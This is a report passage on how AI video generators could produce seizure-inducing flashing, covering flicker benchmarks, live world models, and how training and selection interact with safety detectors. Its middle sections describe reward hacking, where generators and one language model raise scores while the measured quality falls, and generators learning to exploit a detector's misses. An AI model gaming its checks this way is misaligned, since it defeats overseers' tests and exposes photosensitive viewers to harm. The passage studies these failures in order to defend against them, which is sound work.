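Developers do measure flicker, but as a fault in picture quality. VBench, a widely used set of automatic tests for video generators, includes one called "temporal flickering". It uses prompts for still scenes, so that ordinary movement does not count as flicker. The test averages the difference between neighbouring frames over all the pixels and all the pairs of frames, then converts the result into a score, with 100% for a completely still video.

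This score can rank a hazardous clip above a safe one. The grey shape in the worked example for screening tools fails the television limits because it covers 30% of the screen and switches between stored values of 128 and 188 seven times in 0.9 seconds. In a five-second clip at 24 frames a second that is otherwise still, the average difference is only about 1.1 on the 255-point scale, so the clip scores 99.6%. A second clip, in which every pixel shimmers throughout between two values five apart, scores only 98.0%, even though it passes the limits because its luminance never changes by more than 9 cd/m² on a standard screen.

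The ranking is wrong because the score averages over the whole clip, whereas the hazard limits apply to the worst second. The score also uses stored values instead of luminance and does not measure how much of the screen changes at once. The test uses only still scenes, so it has no thunderstorms or nightclubs. A developer who improved a model's score would reduce its shimmer but might not reduce the flashing of its strobe lights.

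### Live worlds and generated interfaces

Sora's output checks examined a finished video, but live generation has no finished file to screen. Runway's *How Real-Time Video Generation Is Changing Online Interaction* (2026) defines the technique as making video frame by frame in response to the user's actions while they watch.

Google announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026 as a real-time simulation with sound (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026). A user describes a world in words or supplies a picture, then moves through the scene and changes it with further instructions. Subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan got access on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026), and developers could build on it a day later (Google, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026).

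Google DeepMind says Genie 4 allows "around a minute" of continuous interaction, while Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that a scene can stay consistent for up to two minutes. Either is long enough for a hazardous sequence, since the Pokémon flicker lasted about four seconds.

Solaris, which Runway announced on 31 August 2026, applies the same idea to software. An ordinary website is code that a browser turns into a picture. Solaris generates the picture directly, and each click or drag affects the next frame. Runway is offering early access on request while it prepares a public launch with partners.

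A live system cannot hold back the whole video while it decides whether to block it. Runway estimates that an interaction stops feeling interactive after about half a second of delay. That is 12 frames at 24 frames a second, the rate in Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026), and the generator uses part of that time. A large reasoning model might be too slow to decide in the time left, but measuring luminance is much faster.

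A live video system could enforce the limit on flash rate because counting flashes doesn't require seeing future frames. Like a playback filter, it could suppress any flash after the third in a second.

According to Gangwar, Genie 4 already works with a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's general-purpose models, which breaks a complicated request into steps and observes the scene to keep them on track. So a monitor can run alongside a live generator. However, counting flashes takes far more frames than following a sequence of events, and nothing in Gangwar's account suggests that the model checks for flashes.

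Checking the first prompt is also less effective when the world is generated live, because the user can change the weather or add objects at any time. A prompt filter has to check every new instruction, and it would still miss flashes caused by the user's own movements, such as turning the camera quickly back and forth past a bright window.

Where the check runs also matters. According to its help page, Project Genie may lower the stream's quality when its servers are busy. If it does this by sending fewer frames, a gradual fade could reach the viewer as a sudden jump. A check on the company's servers would then approve a different video from the one the viewer sees.

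### A different video for every viewer

Broadcasters can test a programme once because everyone sees the same one. A live generator may produce different video each time, even for the same person. Google warns that returning to a world with the same prompts can give different results, and Runway shows Solaris responding in two entirely different ways to the same drag on the same starting picture. A test before release therefore covers only a sample of what the model might show.

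Video games have a similar problem, but a game's designers can find the explosion that caused a failure and change it. A video generator has no individual effect to edit, so its developers would have to retrain the model or filter its output, then run many more sessions to check whether the change worked.

Generated websites would also make WCAG's flashing limit harder to enforce. Runway expects online shops whose layout, colours and products change for each visitor. The limit would still apply where the law requires it, but an accessibility tester could examine only the pages that appeared during the test.

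Harm would also be harder to notice. If 1 session in 1,000 contained a hazardous sequence and 1 user in 4,000 had photosensitive epilepsy, 1 session in 4 million would expose such a person to one. A service with 100 million sessions a year would have about 25 such exposures, spread over the year and each involving a different video. Doctors treating the resulting seizures would have little reason to connect them or to suspect the generator. In 1997, by contrast, hundreds of children fell ill on the same evening, and investigators had a single episode to examine.

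Project Genie lets users download a video of their session, so someone who had a seizure could have the recording tested afterwards for dangerous flashes or patterns. A generated shop or app might leave no such record unless the company kept one.

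## Keeping an optimised generator within safe limits

A check for flashing becomes harder to rely on once developers train the generator to raise a score, because the training changes which videos the check receives.

### How a score could favour flashing

The score, or reward, may come from clicks, viewing time, or a reward model, which is a program that predicts how people would rate a clip. In each round of training, developers adjust the generator to make clips like the high-scoring ones more likely.

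Training a generator to increase viewing time could increase flashing without anyone asking for it. Japanese animators flickered their backgrounds because it made a scene stand out. If flashes make viewers stay slightly longer, clips with flashes will score higher. Suppose that 1% of a generator's clips flash and that each round of training raises the odds of flashing by 5%. After 50 rounds, about 10% would flash. These figures are invented. Flashing might equally drive viewers away, and there seems to be no published test of its effect on viewing time.

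Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company with over 400 million daily users, already uses viewers' clicks, likes and purchases to train a system that generates video advertisements. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which matches advertisements to each person's interests and has a component that adds transitions and visual effects. In a live test, it raised advertising revenue by 1.87% over a strong earlier system, although about half of the gain came from a better way of encoding interests rather than from the generated videos.

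The training includes constraints on video quality and on how well a video matches the person's interests. Cheng and colleagues don't mention any constraint on flashing. Kuaishou may check its advertisements for flashing separately, and it would have time to because the system makes its videos in advance and stores them.

### What generators do to raise their scores

Reward hacking occurs when a score rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls. In several recent studies of video generation, the main symptom was that the pictures stopped moving.

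Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, repeated frames in edited videos to make copies with less movement. A typical combined score, which included a term for consistency between frames, ranked one of these copies above the original in 97% of cases. Human raters preferred the original to even the mildest copy 96% of the time. Training one editing model to raise the combined score reduced movement by 61%, and adjusting individual videos to raise it reduced movement by 55%. A second model produced 19% more movement, so whether movement rises or falls depends on the model as well as the score.

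In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a generator against a fixed reward model. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a standard measure of movement fell from 68.06 to 27.78 and a measure of image quality fell from 67.91 to 64.23. They argue that this happened because the generator soon produced videos unlike any in the reward model's training data, so high scores no longer indicated high quality. Repeatedly refitting the reward model to the generator's latest output prevented the loss of movement, with the movement score ending at 86.72, but image quality still ended at only 64.40.

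A still video cannot flash, so this kind of reward hacking would make seizures less likely. But developers often respond by rewarding movement. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes a motion reward that offsets a picture-quality reward's tendency to favour stillness. Common measures of movement estimate how far things shift between frames, and flicker can register as movement. *Salt* (2026) warns that flicker and abrupt scene changes can raise one such measure, called Dynamic Degree, while the real motion gets worse. In one comparison, Dynamic Degree fell from 76.95 to 54.02 even though the scores for flicker and smoothness improved.

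*ViRDM* (2026) added a training objective based on the same kind of estimate and gained 23.41 points on Dynamic Degree. It warns that such an objective could favour artefacts over meaningful movement, so it does not treat the gain alone as sufficient evidence.

Only one of these studies names flicker as a way for a generator to earn reward. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, write that a generator under strong pressure to produce motion "may prefer high-frequency flicker" or a shaking camera. They give no flash rate, luminance or area, so the flicker can't be checked against seizure limits. There is strong evidence that generators exploit their scores, but none yet that they do so with hazardous flashing. A developer could test for this with little effort by running a screening tool on clips from before and after training.

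### How selection multiplies misses

Suppose that 1 clip in 10,000 is hazardous and that a screening tool catches 99% of hazardous clips. The share of clips that are hazardous and get through is

0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now suppose that the system makes 1,000 candidates for every request, screens them all and delivers the highest-scoring one that passes. If hazardous clips always score highest, one miss among the 1,000 is enough to win. The chance of that is

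1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in 1,000. The tool is exactly as accurate as before, but its misses are now a thousand times as common among the clips that people watch.

The increase depends on how closely the score is linked to the hazard:

| Scores of hazardous clips | Hazardous share of delivered clips |
|---|---|
| No different from those of other clips | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Spread evenly over the top tenth | About 1 in 100,000 |
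| Above those of all other clips | About 1 in 1,000 |

If a service delivered 100 million clips a day to random viewers, the first row implies that it would send a hazardous clip to someone with photosensitive epilepsy about once every 40 days. The last row implies that it would send hazardous clips to 25 such people a day.

Screening only the winner gives almost the same result with 1,000 candidates. With a million candidates, the chance of delivering a hazardous clip rises to 63% if the system screens them all before choosing a winner. If it screens only the winner, the chance cannot exceed the tool's 1% miss rate, provided that the system delivers nothing when the winner fails. That limit would no longer hold if the system kept trying the next-best clip until one passed.

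In practice, selection alone may have little effect. Li, Gao and colleagues found no comparable loss of movement when they only chose the best of several ordinary outputs. Training is more worrying because it changes the generator, so the rate of hazardous clips may not stay at 1 in 10,000.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a language model to produce answers that an imperfect checker would accept. Accepted answers rose from 69.5% to 99.4% of the total, while correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. This checker was far worse than a good screening tool, since 39% of all answers were wrong but accepted before training began. A better checker should slow this decline in correctness, but training can still reinforce any miss that earns a high score.

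### Optimising against the edge of a limit

Even a tool that caught every violation would pass everything the limits allow. Jordan and Vanderheiden describe the limits as a trade-off between protecting many people, keeping the rules simple and leaving room for creative work. This is reasonable for television, where few programmes come near the limits by accident. An optimised generator may come near them routinely, because any reward for stronger flashing keeps increasing until a clip fails.

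Content that meets just one of the limits also passes, and its residual risk could be as high as 3% for rate, 7% for luminance or 39% for area, against an estimated 0.1% if it meets all three. A generator whose score rises with all three measurements would score highest by meeting only the limit that lowers its score least, and that could be the one that protects viewers least. Without evidence about the score, a cautious developer should therefore assume that viewers have only the protection of the weakest limit, which leaves 390 times as many people at risk as the 0.1% estimate. Among the roughly 15,000 photosensitive people in a country of 60 million, that would be 5,850 people at risk instead of 15.

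This is a worst case, and optimising for a score based on viewing time might never take a clip that far. But the 0.1% figure is not safe to plan with, because it depends on assuming independence, which is doubtful.

Developers could close much of this gap by limiting the residual risk itself. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the shares of photosensitive people who would still respond to a clip's flash rate, luminance change and area, each estimated with the other two at their most provocative. In effect, the present limits pass a clip if

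p₁ ≤ 3% or p₂ ≤ 7% or p₃ ≤ 39%.

A stricter rule would be

min(p₁, p₂, p₃) ≤ 3%.

Under this rule, a small area or a faint change would make fast flashing acceptable only if it protected people as well as a slow rate does. As long as weakening a flash in another respect never makes it more dangerous, at most 3% of photosensitive people would respond to anything that passed.

WCAG's stricter criterion, 2.3.2, achieves nearly the same thing more simply by prohibiting more than three flashes a second at any size or brightness, but it would fail a video for showing a twinkling star. To be usable on video, the criterion would need a minimum flash size and strength, though both could be far below the present limits.

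### Rejection, penalties, constraints and correction

Developers can use a detector in at least four ways. In the table, s is a clip's score, h is the detector's reading, c is the limit, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

| Remedy | Rule | What happens when the detector misses a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Deliver the clip only if h ≤ c | The viewer sees it, but the generator does not change |
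| Penalty | Train on s − λ × max(0, h − c) | The clip keeps its full score, and training makes similar clips more likely |
| Hard constraint | Train on s if h ≤ c, and otherwise give the lowest possible score | The same as with a penalty |
| Correction | If h > c, replace the clip with the most similar one that has h ≤ c | The viewer sees the original clip |

Even when the detector works, a high enough score can outweigh the penalty. If the penalty weight λ is 2, a clip that exceeds the limit by 0.1 loses 0.2. If the flashing raised the clip's score by 0.3, the clip still gains 0.1 overall.

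Kuaishou's system uses a penalty of this kind:

R = R(feedback) − λ₁ × max(0, τ₁ − R(interest)) − λ₂ × max(0, τ₂ − R(quality)).

Each R is a reward and each τ is the minimum for the corresponding reward. The system adjusts the two penalty weights during training according to how far the videos fall short. This is better than using fixed weights because the penalties grow if violations persist, but a single video can still fall short if its feedback is good enough. For the component that makes the videos, Cheng and colleagues set the minimums 1.1 standard deviations above the earlier model's average. A relative standard makes sense for quality, but the limit on flashing should be absolute because the earlier model might itself produce hazardous flashing.

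Weighting flicker as one part of a larger score is weaker still. *EmoReward* (2026), a method for training generators to convey emotion, combines low flicker with smooth movement, a steady camera and consistency between frames. Each part of this score has a fixed range, so even the worst flicker can lower a clip's score by no more than that part's weight. The score also rewards a level of activity that matches the intended emotional arousal, which could conflict with the flicker term in an exciting scene.

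Under a hard constraint, no score can compensate for a violation. But training can enforce the constraint only on the clips the generator makes during training. A new request might still produce a violation, so the finished system would also need to reject or correct clips that break the limits.

Correction is the most practical remedy for live video, where rejecting a frame leaves a gap. Developers who combine it with training should calculate the score from the corrected clip. Otherwise the generator is still rewarded for flashes that the corrector removes, and viewers would see those flashes if the corrector failed. A corrector that limits every change, like FFmpeg's filter, does not need to recognise a hazard first, but it offers little protection against hazards it does not measure, such as stationary stripes.

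Developers also commonly limit how far training can move a generator from its original version, one of several defences listed in *SHIFT* (2026). They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each output. This helps to preserve general quality but is a poor defence against a rare hazard. If only the hazardous share changes, from q to p, the divergence is

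p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

A generator's rate of seizure-inducing clips can rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 with a KL divergence from the original model of as little as 0.60 nats. Picking the highest-scoring of four clips gives a divergence of about 0.64 nats, and few developers would consider that a drastic change.

### A margin and a separate detector

Adding a margin m means lowering the limit from c to c − m. This protects against small errors, such as compression that slightly strengthens a flash or a screen that is brighter than the detector assumes. To allow for screens with a peak of 500 cd/m² instead of 200, a developer could lower the luminance limit from 20 to 8 cd/m². A margin also keeps the generator's output away from the original limit, where the residual risk is highest. It doesn't protect against a hazard that the detector cannot measure, because the reading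 might be zero.

To catch those hazards, developers need a second detector that works differently and plays no part in training, so that the generator has no chance to learn what it misses. If the second detector also catches 99% of hazards, and its misses are unrelated to those of the first, checking the winning clip with it would reduce the figure from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000.

It is hard to guarantee that two detectors' misses will be unrelated. HardingFPA and PEAT run versions of the same engine, so using one for training and the other for the final check would add little protection. Developers could also accidentally optimise against the second detector, for instance by trying many versions of a generator and releasing the one whose videos that detector passes most often.

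A second detector kept out of training also gives an early warning. If it flags more and more clips while the first detector's pass rate rises, the generator is probably learning to exploit the first. *EgoForge* (2026) reports a similar check on a generator of first-person video, though not for flashing. After training, the generator improved on four measures that were not part of its reward. The researchers also scored a deliberately bad video, a single still image of the finished task. One part of the reward gave it 0.82, but the overall reward was 0.44, below the median of 0.68 for generated videos. Before training starts, developers could likewise score clips known to fail the flashing limits to see whether the reward favours them.

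Su and colleagues refitted their reward model during training, and they could use existing videos that people had judged good or bad. Refitting a seizure detector during training is harder because nobody can safely label a stream of new clips by watching which ones cause seizures.

### A stress test for visual implants

Developers of visual implants have a similar problem but must meet stricter limits. These devices aim to restore some sight by stimulating the retina or the visual cortex with electrodes. In newer designs, a neural network turns each camera image into instructions for the electrodes. Developers train these networks to produce a recognisable picture, but too much current or charge can damage tissue.

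Downing, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzing the brain*, searched nine such networks for unsafe instructions. Downing and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in the *Journal of Neural Engineering* in April 2026. Six of the networks were for retinal implants and three for cortical ones, and all the tests were simulations. The team checked four limits, in which p is the duration of a pulse in milliseconds, f is the number of pulses a second and a is the current at an electrode:

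| Limit | Quantity | Retinal implants | Cortical implants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each two-part pulse must fit into its cycle | 2p | 1000/f | Always met |
| Charge at one electrode | p × a | 0.628 microcoulombs | 0.0204 microcoulombs |
| Total current | Sum of all a | 6 milliamps | 3.6 milliamps |
| Active electrodes | Number with a > 0 | 100 | 30 |

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it large numbers of altered inputs. The program began with ordinary images and changed them at random, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening them. It passed each altered image through the network and checked the instructions against the limits. If an image produced something new, the program kept it as a starting point for further changes.

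The team compared eleven ways of guiding the search. One of the two best divided each measurement by its safety limit, so that a value of 1 was exactly at the limit, and favoured images that reached values the search had not yet produced. This pushed the search towards the limits and then past them. Making tiny changes to the worst image so far found many more violations, but they were nearly all alike, so the total was a misleading measure of the network's faults.

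The original retinal network produced more than 500,000 violations of the pulse and charge limits in a search designed to find them, so the count does not show how often they would occur in normal use. Existing implants also have safeguards that reduce or block unsafe stimulation. Downing and colleagues point out that these protect the patient but hide whether the network was behaving safely.

Penalties during training had mixed effects on the later retinal networks. Penalising both long pulses and certain frequencies reduced the number of impossible pulses but increased charge violations. Penalising only long pulses reduced charge violations but increased total-current violations. Clipping the frequency reduced impossible pulses the most and barely affected the predicted picture, with an error of 0.0628 compared with 0.0625 without clipping. The cortical networks could not produce impossible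 pulses because their pulse duration and frequency were fixed, but all of them still produced other violations.

Much of this method would work for video. A program could vary the prompts, starting pictures and user movements, and measure how close each clip came to the limits on rate, luminance and area. An outside auditor could run it, because it would not need access to the generator's internals. The results for penalties also suggest testing every limit after each change, since a generator that flashes less often might flash over a larger area.

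Video generators are harder to search in other respects. An implant network turns one image into a few hundred numbers, whereas a video generator needs far more computation for each clip and may respond differently to the same prompt. A search that finds nothing does not prove that a generator is safe. If a search finds hazardous clips, testers should measure them without watching them and delete them after recording the results.

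### Hazards without a limit

All these remedies need something to measure and a limit to compare it with. For dark rooms, gradual changes and long sequences, the limits are guesses or do not exist. Jordan and Vanderheiden also raise the problem of a flashing object that moves across the screen. If viewers follow it with their eyes, it stays in the centre of their view, and nobody knows how software should count that. An optimised generator could also produce combinations of colour, pattern and movement that no human editor has tried.

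To find out whether generated clips are dangerous, researchers would have to show them to photosensitive volunteers during an EEG. They could start with weak versions, increase the strength gradually and stop at the first photoparoxysmal response. Hospitals that already test patients with a strobe lamp could ask some of them to watch a few short clips in the same session. Releasing different versions to the public and waiting for complaints would be unethical, because the people at risk would not have agreed to it and many would not know they were at risk.

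Such studies can identify hazards but can hardly show that a risk is tiny. If none of 100 photosensitive volunteers responds to a clip, the share of photosensitive people who would respond could still be as high as about 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 volunteers, or one in five of the photosensitive people in a country of 60 million. Developers would also have to keep the recordings out of any reward used to optimise the generator, except perhaps a reward for weaker responses, because the same data could guide a search for clips that provoke stronger responses.

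### Linking a seizure to a clip that one person saw

Some hazards will therefore be discovered only when somebody has a seizure. This works to some extent for television, because viewers complain and Ofcom can examine the programme they all saw. Jordan and Vanderheiden mention a study in which five photosensitive people discussed virtual reality and thought warnings from other users might help. Such warnings are of little use for a clip that only one person will ever see.

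An investigator would need a record of the frames as they appeared on the screen, after any correction or loss of quality. The prompt would not be enough, since the same prompt may produce a different video next time. The record should also include the version of the generator, the device, its brightness setting and the detector's readings.

Keeping a recording of every session would be expensive and intrusive. A device could instead hold the last few minutes and delete them unless the user reported a problem. It could also keep a much smaller record by dividing the picture into an eight-by-eight grid and storing the average red, green and blue in each square 24 times a second, which takes about 280 kilobytes a minute. That would reveal most large flashes without showing much of what the person was watching, though it would miss fine stripes and small flashing areas.

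A report of a seizure would not prove that the video caused it, because many photosensitive people also have seizures that light does not provoke, and some of these will happen in front of a screen by chance. Investigators could compare the minute before each seizure with other minutes that the same person watched safely. If flashing or some other feature was consistently stronger in the minutes before seizures, it would be a good candidate for testing on volunteers. Any one company might receive only a handful of reports, so this would work much better if companies sent them to a shared body for comparison.
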